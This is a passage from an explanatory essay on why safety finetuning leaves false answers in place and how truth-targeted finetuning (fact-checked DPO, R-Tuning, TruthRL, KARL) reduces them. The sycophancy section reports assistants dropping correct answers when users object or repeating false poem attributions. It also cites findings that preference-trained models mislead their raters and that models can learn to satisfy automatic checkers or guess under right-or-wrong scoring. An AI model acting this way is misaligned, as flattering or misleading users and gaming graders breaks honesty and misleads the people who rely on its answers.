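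Neither study measures how many false answers the cue could prevent in ordinary use. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to alter the model's answers, which suggests they had found only part of the mechanism.

### What a model says and what it knows

The second premise is a version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *LIMA* (2023) made well known. According to the hypothesis, a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and finetuning teaches it which format to use when responding to users. The evidence was a model finetuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. On a set of 300 prompts, crowdworkers preferred its responses to those of a version of Alpaca trained on 52,000 examples and those of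 DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

This result shows how little finetuning a model needs to produce responses that people like. It is less direct evidence of what the model knows, because a crowdworker may prefer a clear answer without noticing that it is false.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) splits the hypothesis into separate claims, including that all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining and that later training mostly changes its style. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) summarises the critics' main finding that format and style stop improving after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more data. Later training can therefore change more than a model's style.

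Part of the dispute is over definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that neither side had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely, and proposes a measure based on the length of the program needed to get good performance from a model. In tests on SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, finetuned versions needed much shorter programs than pretrained ones to reach the same strong performance. On this account, finetuning makes an existing ability much easier to use. This matters to a patient with an ordinary question, because a fact helps her only if the model gives it to her.

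Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when finetuning introduces new facts. They used PaLM 2-S, a pretrained model from Google, and short questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To check whether the model could already answer a question, they asked it with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, for 170 answers per question. If none was correct, they classed the fact as unknown.

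They then finetuned the model on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts, keeping the total number of examples the same. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. When accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown examples barely changed the results.

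Training for 50 passes forced the model to learn everything, and its accuracy on other questions fell. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship in an equation:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned. If half the examples are unknown, learning that half lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. In the experiment with such a dataset, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes.

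The model also lost facts it had known before. When Gekhman and colleagues trained it only on unknown facts, its accuracy on the questions it had previously answered most reliably was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on types of question that weren't in the training data, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

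*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two explanations from later research. One is that a finetuned model answers unfamiliar questions the way it was trained to answer unfamiliar examples. If those examples all had confident answers, the model learns to answer confidently even when it lacks the knowledge. The other is that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts, so a city name from one training example might appear in the answer to a different question.

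The first explanation suggests a remedy, which Gekhman and colleagues tried. In the dataset where half the facts were unknown, they replaced the answers to the unknown half with "I don't know". They report accuracy only on the questions that the model answered. Multiplying by the share of questions answered gives the results for all questions:

| Answers to the unknown half of the training data | Length of training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
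|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | Until accuracy peaked | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Original answers | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Until accuracy peaked | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At peak accuracy, the new labels cut wrong answers by more than half but also reduced correct answers by about 7 per 100 questions. The scoring required an exact match, so some answers marked wrong may have been right but worded differently. The result shows that finetuning can greatly reduce false answers without adding any knowledge. This is the strongest objection to using the second premise to explain why false answers persist.

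The choice of examples also affected how well the model used what it already knew. Training on facts that it sometimes got right worked better than training on facts that it always got right, with 69.9% accuracy compared with 60.1% on questions about the less certain facts. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining but learns more than style from finetuning.

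These experiments used a single model and short factual questions, and 50 passes is far more than developers need for refusal training. Refusal examples also contain few new facts, so they can do little damage of this kind. Still, it follows from the second premise that a few hundred refusals won't teach a model a ballot deadline or a drug dose that it never learned.

### Training signals other than truth

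Preference training rewards the answers labellers prefer, so it should make a model more truthful when they prefer truthful answers. But a labeller who shares a user's misconception, or who doesn't check the answer, may choose a false one. Training on such choices can teach a model sycophancy.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the largest Llama 2 chat model. In one experiment, they asked a factual question and then objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 correctly answered that China produced the most rice in 2020, but after the objection it apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants sometimes gave up correct answers even after stating high confidence in them.

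In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure". This lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2 and the smallest for GPT-4. A patient might do the same by writing that she thinks vitamin C can replace chemotherapy but isn't certain. Sharma and colleagues also asked the assistants to analyze 15 famous poems, crediting each to the wrong poet. Every assistant could name the real poets, but the assistants often repeated the false attribution without correcting it.

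To find out whether human preferences encourage this behaviour, the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's early comparison data. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the labeller's choice:

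$$p(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23}\alpha_i\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ does, and 0 if neither does, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. The model predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on held-out data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response labellers preferred. Labellers were also more likely to prefer the more truthful response.

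No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Preference training can still amplify a small advantage, as in the earlier example of the bakery names. If agreeing with the user raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, training with $\beta=0.1$ can multiply the odds of the agreeable response by about 11. Training would still favour a truthful response with a larger reward, so the result depends on which quality the labellers reward more in each case.

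When Sharma and colleagues selected responses using the reward model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also made a less sycophantic version of the reward model by adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation it scored. When they generated several responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, the modified version yielded more truthful answers than the original. The original reward model had therefore sometimes scored a less truthful response above a more truthful one.

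Later studies support the wider point that training for another goal can reduce accuracy. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that preference-trained models could mislead the people rating them, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to sound warmer made them less reliable. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), training for persuasion lowered accuracy.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) dispute the usual explanation for sycophancy. They tested SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, three open models with released versions from each stage of training. In one of their three tests, they asked the models mathematical and medical questions, then pushed back with increasingly elaborate objections. The table shows how often, in percent, the models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

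| Model | Pretrained | After supervised finetuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

Preference training reduced this kind of sycophancy in two of the three models. The other two tests measured agreement with users' opinions and flattering or overly accommodating personal advice. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Even in those four, the score after supervised finetuning was already at least 92% of the score after preference training.

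To look for the source in the training data, Yang and colleagues then extracted a direction associated with sycophancy from each model's internal state and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model were supervised finetuning data. They stress that this doesn't prove those datasets caused the behaviour. The models' makers may also have used responses written by other preference-trained assistants, in which case human preferences could still have contributed indirectly.

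In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) also measured sycophancy at successive stages, using 13 versions of models from five families. They found that pretrained models rarely dropped a stated answer when a user objected, but every version with later training did drop answers. This seems to contradict the high scores for pretrained models in the table. Pretrained models haven't learned to hold a conversation, so their scores may depend heavily on how the researchers set up the exchange and which responses they discarded as incoherent.

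In both studies, finetuned models were sycophantic before preference training started. This weakens the claim that human preferences cause most sycophancy, but not the premise that safety finetuning leaves false answers in place. Supervised finetuning rewards a model equally for reproducing the chosen response whether that response is true or false, so a developer who wants truthful answers has to choose examples or rewards that favour them at every stage. Zhu and colleagues' model improved on TruthfulQA after preference training on comparisons that covered honesty, which suggests that such data can help.

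### Errors that begin in pretraining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, argue that pretraining produces such errors and that later scoring rewards models for continuing to guess.

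Their mathematical argument begins with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of plausible statements that are valid and $\mathcal E$ the set that are errors. The judge sees a mixture in which half the statements come from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can act as the judge, by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$ and rejecting it otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements that it misjudges, and the training text contains no errors, then the share of errors among the model's own outputs satisfies

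$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the accepted statements and their share of the training text.

The proof considers the judge's two kinds of mistake:

- If the judge accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$. The probability of producing one of the accepted errors is therefore at least as large as their share of all errors.
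- If the judge rejects valid statements, each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal E|$, so together they have at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$. In the training text they may be much more common. A well-calibrated model must give about the same total probability to rejected statements as the text does, so most of that probability has to fall on errors.

For a question about a person's birthday, for example, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is only about 0.5%. If the birthday never appeared in the training data, no pattern in other people's birthdays can reveal it, so the judge will often fail to tell the right date from the wrong ones. As a result, a model that fits the training text well must sometimes produce a wrong date.

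Kalai and colleagues also derive a bound from the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, which is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. It serves as an estimate of how much the data leave out, because a collection with many facts seen only once has probably missed many others. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, with $N$ training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

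$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\delta-\frac{2}{m}-s_N,\qquad s_N=\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N}$$

Here $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and $s_N$ is a margin for chance that shrinks as the training data grow. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per question and perfect calibration, the model must err at least 18% of the time. With 10,000 examples, $s_N$ is about 0.9, so the formula gives no useful lower limit on the error rate.

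Assuming error-free training text makes the result stronger, since real text also contains myths that a model can copy. *Innovation* (2026) points out a limitation of an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, which defined a fact as anything in the distribution of documents that the training data came from. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it's true. The 2025 version lets the analyst decide which statements count as errors, but still assumes that none of them occur in the training text.

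The bound doesn't prove that finetuned models must give false answers. Kalai and colleagues say that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. A system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do arithmetic with a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never give a false answer if its database was correct, but it would imitate ordinary text poorly, so $\delta$ would be large. Finetuning can also reduce false answers by allowing a larger $\delta$.

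Models also make errors that don't come from missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", giving 2 or 3 instead of 1, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 counted correctly by spelling the word out. Training a model to reason can thus remove a class of false answers.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues also attribute false answers to the way models are tested after pretraining. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that is 25% confident in an answer would earn 0.25 points on average by guessing, so it should guess rather than abstain. The same is true even if the model is almost certainly wrong.

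Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still earns 0. With $t=0.75$, the penalty is 3 points. (Their text gives 2, but that doesn't match their formula.) The guess at 25% confidence then earns

$$0.25\times 1-0.75\times 3=-2$$

so the model does better by abstaining. For any confidence $p$, answering is better than abstaining when

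$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t)>(1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p>t$. The break-even confidence is therefore exactly the stated threshold. The table shows the average score for answering at three levels of confidence:

| Confidence in the answer | $t=0$ (no penalty) | $t=0.5$ (penalty 1) | $t=0.75$ (penalty 3) | $t=0.9$ (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −6.50 |
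| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |

Most well-known benchmarks fit the first column. Of ten that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades responses from 1 to 10, but an abstention might still score lower than a flawed answer with made-up details. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few tests for false answers wouldn't change the incentive much if the tests that determine a model's ranking still reward guessing.

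Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. If a search fails to find the deadline for a postal ballot, a model marked only right or wrong still does better by naming a date than by saying it doesn't know. But a voter who relies on a wrong date may lose her vote, whereas one who is told the model doesn't know will go to the election office.

A benchmark score affects a model's weights only if the developer trains or selects the model to improve it, and developers can use other rewards. OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of SimpleQA's questions, although an older model that almost never abstained had slightly higher accuracy. The fourth premise therefore describes a commercial and scientific incentive, which a developer can resist if it accepts a lower score on some leaderboards.

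The incentive to guess also comes from outside safety finetuning. A refusal dataset neither rewards nor penalises a guess about someone's birthday. Training the same model on tasks graded as right or wrong can encourage guessing, no matter how well the model has learned to refuse requests for help with burglary.

### Calibration before and after preference training

To abstain at the right times, a model needs some measure of how likely it is to be wrong. When a well-calibrated model is 70% confident, it is right about 70% of the time. Pretraining encourages calibration because if a model systematically gave too much probability to some group of statements, reducing that probability would lower its loss.

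OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compares the model's calibration before and after reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the pretrained model gave to the options closely matched how often those options were correct. The match was worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues, who reprint the comparison, note that pretrained models are often well calibrated, but later training may optimize for rewards that don't preserve calibration.

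The exact solution to the preference-training objective shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model gives option A a probability of 60% and option B 40%, and that these match how often each is right. If the reward for A is higher by 0.2 and $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the odds of A by about 7.4:

$$\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times 7.4\approx 11$$

The model now gives A a probability of about 92%, but A is still right only 60% of the time. The change may help a user who sees only one answer, because always choosing A is right more often than sampling from the original probabilities. But the new probability is a much worse guide to when the model should abstain.

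A perfectly calibrated model can still give false answers. When it answers with 60% confidence, it is wrong four times in ten, and the user may get no warning. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose testing for "behavioral calibration", meaning that a model answers when its chance of being right is above a stated threshold and abstains otherwise. A model could pass this test without giving its confidence as a number.

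A model's stated confidence can also differ from its internal signals. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure that it knew an unknown entity, it leaned towards "yes", although its internal state distinguished known from unknown entities. Pressure from a user can further weaken the link between a model's confidence and its replies. Yao and colleagues found that when an objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. A well-calibrated model would still mislead users if its replies did not reflect its confidence.

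### Limits that any finetuning would face

Developers who finetune a model choose whether to include examples of it saying it doesn't know, whether labellers should check facts and how to score guesses. In ordinary refusal training, they make none of these choices in favour of truth, so there is little reason to expect this training to reduce false answers to honest questions. A developer could make all of these choices differently and still be finetuning, so most of the argument is about the choices rather than finetuning in general.

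Missing knowledge is harder to overcome. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, training a model to say "I don't know" more than halved the number of wrong answers but also lowered the share of correct ones. A short finetuning run can teach a model to say that it doesn't know a voter's ballot deadline, but the model needs a source that contains the date to give her the right answer.

Training a model to abstain when it is uncertain also won't help with false beliefs that it holds with confidence. If the pretraining data repeat a myth often enough, the model's internal state may look the same as it does for a well-established fact. Someone then has to supply the correct answer, or at least a reward that depends on it. The four premises don't rule this out, but checking facts takes more work than checking whether a model has refused.

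## Finetuning aimed at truth

Finetuning can reduce false answers when its data or rewards depend on truth. In several experiments on open models, this training cut errors by more than half. Some of the models also gave more correct information, while others made fewer errors mainly because they answered fewer questions.

Factuality training needs a way to distinguish true statements from false ones, such as reference answers, an encyclopaedia or a web search.

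### Preference pairs ranked by checked facts

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites a project in which professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check each model-written biography. Checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. Tian and colleagues therefore automated the checking.

The researchers had a Llama model with 7 billion parameters write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. GPT-3.5 split each biography into single claims, such as a birth year, and a smaller model checked the claims against Wikipedia. A biography's score was the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. For any two biographies of the same person, the one with the higher score became the preferred response, which gave up to 45 pairs per person. The researchers then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. They did the same with answers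 to six questions about each of 150 medical conditions.

The table shows the average number of correct and wrong facts per response, on people and conditions that the model hadn't seen in training.

| Llama-2-7B | Biographies: correct | Biographies: wrong | Medical answers: correct | Medical answers: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning only | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| – then DPO on facts checked against Wikipedia | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |
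| – then DPO on a model's own confidence | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |
| Meta's chat version | 19.03 | 6.41 | 9.63 | 5.50 |

Training on checked facts reduced errors by 61% in biographies and 49% in medical answers. The number of correct facts rose in both, so the model didn't become more accurate just by writing less.

The confidence-based method scored claims without an encyclopaedia. The researchers turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and used the share of answers that matched the most common one as the score. The method also reduced errors, but a myth that the model repeated all 20 times would get a perfect score.

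A model can also learn to satisfy an automatic checker without becoming more accurate. To test for this, Tian and colleagues asked human reviewers to check responses from an earlier Llama model against Wikipedia. The reviewers rated 58% of the facts in its biographies correct before factuality training and 85% after. For medical answers, the share rose from 66% to 84%.

The gains were smaller when the researchers started from Meta's chat model, which had already gone through preference training. Errors per biography fell from 6.41 to 4.06, but errors per medical answer fell only from 5.50 to 5.25. All of these tests used the same kinds of tasks as the training.

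*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to general instructions. Its pilot study showed that more accurate training text can produce a less accurate model. A pretrained Llama-2-7B made 22.0 errors per biography on its own and 15.9 when it could consult retrieved text. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer the biographies written with retrieved text, and it made 34.9 errors when it had no such text to consult. When they instead used pairs of biographies the model had written from its own knowledge, and trained it to prefer the one with more correct facts, it made 20.7. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that training a model to state unfamiliar facts can make it less accurate elsewhere.

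In their full method, Lin and colleagues separated requests for facts from other requests, such as one for a story about a pig that goes to the moon. For supervised finetuning, they used the pretrained model's own answers to the factual requests and human-written answers to the rest. For DPO, they combined ordinary preference data with pairs of answers ranked by fact-checking.

| Llama-2-70B | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Preferred to the standard model on general instructions |
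|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with worked examples | 15.3 | 13.5 | – |
| Standard supervised finetuning | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| – then standard DPO ("the standard model") | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| – then DPO on checked facts alone | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| Full method | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

The model trained with the full method made 19% fewer errors than one trained the standard way and followed instructions about equally well. But it still made more than twice as many errors per biography as the pretrained model, partly because it wrote longer answers. Standard DPO had rewarded long, detailed responses, and the factuality pairs undid only part of the resulting increase in errors.

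Factuality training can also make answers too short. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out that removing false statements shortens a response, so a model trained with DPO may learn just to write shorter ones. Researchers can reduce this effect by pairing responses of similar length. *Mask-DPO* (2025) instead labels individual sentences, so that the model learns only from the correct ones in the preferred response and the incorrect ones in the rejected response. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) needs only a yes-or-no factuality label for each response, which it uses to correct preferences that conflict with the facts.

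### Training a model to abstain

Other methods train a model to admit when it lacks a fact. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every question in a training set once and compared its answers with the correct ones. They added "I am sure" to the examples it got right and "I am unsure" to those it got wrong, then trained the model on both groups with ordinary supervised finetuning. In a variant, they replaced the answers in the second group with "I don't know".

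R-Tuning improved accuracy on the questions the models answered. In most tests it also made their confidence a better guide to which answers were right. But accuracy on answered questions doesn't measure how many correct answers the training removed.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions from voters, 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. One developer makes it abstain on every second question, regardless of difficulty. Another trains it to recognise 25 questions on which it would have given 5 correct answers and 20 wrong ones.

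| Model | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Abstains on every second question | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60% |
| Abstains on the 25 least certain questions | 55 | 20 | 25 | 73% |

Both developers halved the model's errors, but the first also lost 30 correct answers and the second lost 5. Accuracy on answered questions shows the difference here, but it can also mislead, because a model that answered one question correctly and declined the other 99 would score 100%. A report on factuality training therefore has to give both wrong and correct answers as shares of all questions, with abstentions making up the rest.

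*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions for R-Tuning, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the variant with "I don't know". They trained the model on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and also tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. There, wrong answers fell from 18.0% to 1.9%, but correct answers fell from 81.7% to 10.3%. About 18% of the added abstentions replaced errors. Abstaining at random would have done about as well, because about 18% of the original answers were wrong.

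The result on Natural Questions was better. About 73% of the added abstentions replaced errors, compared with the 59% expected from random abstention. R-Tuning had therefore taught the model something about which questions it could answer correctly, but this transferred poorly to another kind of question.

### Rewards for correct answers, errors and abstentions

Reinforcement learning can give an abstention its own reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. A model that is right with probability $p$ earns $2p-1$ on average by answering, so answering beats abstaining only when $p$ is above 50%. This is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, with the threshold set at 50%.

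The researchers trained the model with GRPO, which compares several responses to the same question. Each response receives an advantage, which determines whether training makes it more or less likely:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$ and $G$ is the number of responses. If a group of eight contains two correct answers, four errors and two abstentions, the mean reward is −0.25, so the abstentions have a positive advantage and become more likely. With four correct answers and two errors instead, the mean is 0.25 and the abstentions become less likely. If errors and abstentions had the same score, abstentions would become less likely in both cases.

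Wei and colleagues trained their models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. On its test questions, with no documents to consult, Llama-3.1-8B's error rate fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, while its abstentions rose from 15.4% to 45.0%. Its correct answers fell only from 40.1% to 38.7%, so nearly all the added abstentions replaced errors. Qwen2.5-7B's errors fell more, from 48.1% to 8.7%, but so did its correct answers, from 30.6% to 24.9%.

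Ordinary supervised finetuning on the right answers, by contrast, raised Llama's error rate to 71.1% and lowered its share of correct answers to 28.9%, because the model stopped abstaining and guessed instead.

A developer can adjust the balance through the reward for abstaining. If that reward is $a$, answering pays when $2p-1>a$, that is, when $p$ is above $(1+a)/2$. Wei and colleagues tried three values on CRAG, this time with retrieved documents:

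| Reward for abstaining | Confidence at which answering pays | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 errors and about one correct answer per 100 questions. Raising it again to 0.5 removed 3.6 more errors but also 6.1 correct answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that this reward controls the trade-off, and that moderate values can reduce errors without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

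Gao and colleagues had less success with Wei and colleagues' reward. Early in training, many groups of responses contained only errors and abstentions. Abstaining always earned a higher reward than answering in these groups, so the model could learn to abstain before it learned to answer better. In some runs it ended up abstaining on every question. All its responses then received the same reward, so it had no differences to learn from.

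Their own method, KARL, makes the reward depend on whether any response in the group is correct. If at least one is, correct answers receive 1 and both errors and abstentions receive −1. If none is, abstentions receive 1 and errors −1. At first, half of the training questions use a simpler reward, given only for correct answers, which encourages the model to keep attempting answers.

The table compares the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. All the finetuned models trained on Natural Questions, and BioASQ tests them on biomedical questions.

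| Training | Natural Questions: correct | Natural Questions: wrong | BioASQ: correct | BioASQ: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but told it may abstain | 38.7% | 55.3% | 55.8% | 43.9% |
| Supervised finetuning on correct answers | 40.0% | 60.0% | 53.4% | 46.6% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 27.9% | 6.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward only for correct answers | 56.3% | 43.7% | 66.0% | 34.0% |
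| Reinforcement learning, rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 39.0% | 4.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 57.7% | 9.5% |

Rewarding only correct answers produced the most correct answers and no abstentions. It also turned some errors into correct answers, even on biomedical questions outside the training set. Finetuning probably made the model better at using facts it already knew, though it may also have taught it to phrase answers in a way the automatic judge accepted.

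Whether KARL is better than the simpler rewards depends on how much harm an error does. On Natural Questions, KARL gave 7.8 more correct answers per 100 questions and 5.2 more wrong ones, so it is better only if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. On BioASQ, the limit is about 3.4 times. A quiz player would prefer KARL, but a patient asking about chemotherapy might prefer the model that abstains more.

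KARL also encourages some poor guesses. If a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 57% chance of containing at least one correct answer. In most groups, the reward would therefore treat the question as one the model can answer, even though 90% of its answers are wrong.

### A reward for responses without contradictions

Long answers are hard to classify as correct, wrong or abstaining. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a response a reward of 1 if a checking model found no contradiction between it and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. Even a long response therefore received no reward if the checking model found a single contradiction.

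An abstention contradicts nothing, so it received the same reward as a correct answer. The KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, discouraged it from always abstaining. The exact solution from the account of preference training illustrates this. Suppose a model originally gives a correct answer 30% of the time, a wrong one 60% of the time and "I don't know" 10% of the time. With a very small penalty, the ideal trained model almost never gives the wrong answer. Correct answers and abstentions keep their three-to-one ratio, so it answers correctly 75% of the time and abstains 25% of the time. If it originally never gave the correct answer, it would nearly always abstain.

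Real training falls well short of this ideal. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, and tested it on two sets of short factual questions, telling it to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The average share of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. When the researchers instead told the model to guess, it was about as accurate as before training, so the training had preserved its knowledge and mainly changed when it gave an answer.

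In long answers, the share of false claims fell by 39.3% relative to the original model, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by only 1.4%, compared with 22.8% after training on a reward that gave partial credit for accuracy. The loss was small partly because the researchers stopped training the model if its score on any test of general ability dropped by more than 10%.

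This reward still gives 1 to a response with an invented detail if the retrieved pages don't mention that detail, because they then can't contradict it. Requiring support for every claim would catch more inventions but would also penalise true claims for which the search found no support.

### Search and citations at answer time

Retrieved text can give a model facts that its weights lack. In Lin and colleagues' pilot study, the pretrained model made fewer errors when it was given retrieved text, and its correct facts per biography rose from 14.4 to 18.6.

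Wei and colleagues tested their models with and without retrieved documents, so we can compare search with factuality training. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's averages over four question sets.

| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Retrieved documents only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Truth-based training only | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Both | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

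With documents alone, Llama answered more questions correctly but made no fewer errors, because it also abstained less. Finetuning alone greatly reduced its errors but added no correct answers. Combining the two worked better than either alone on both measures. Documents helped Qwen2.5-7B more, reducing its errors from 61.4% to 46.5% without finetuning, so the effect of search depends on how well a model uses the documents it finds.

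Search helped least on MuSiQue, whose questions require a model to combine several facts. Before truth-based training, the Llama model answered 12.5% of the questions correctly and 73.0% wrongly, even with documents. After training, wrong answers fell to 15.9%, but correct answers rose only to 15.0%.

The documents can also be irrelevant or wrong, as Wei and colleagues warn. In the election audits, some chatbots repeated a fabricated allegation until fact-checks appeared online. Training a model to rely on its sources would not lead it to abstain in such a case.

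Citations help users find these errors, but they don't prevent them. A voter can follow a link to the election office's page and check the deadline the chatbot gave. If the page is out of date or the chatbot misread it, the answer is still wrong, and the link may make the voter trust it more. In Forum AI's audit, buried errors were most likely in the answers with the strongest-looking citations.

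Researchers have therefore also begun to train models that use search to abstain. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) adapts R-Tuning to these models, training them to refuse to answer when they lack the knowledge even with retrieved text. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents, which decide what to look up. Its basic reward for abstaining is $1-p$, where $p$ is the agent's estimated chance of answering correctly. If that chance is 20%, abstaining earns 0.8 and answering earns 0.2 on average. A further penalty for abstaining more often than these estimates imply should discourage the agent from avoiding questions it could answer.

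### A possible cost in refusals

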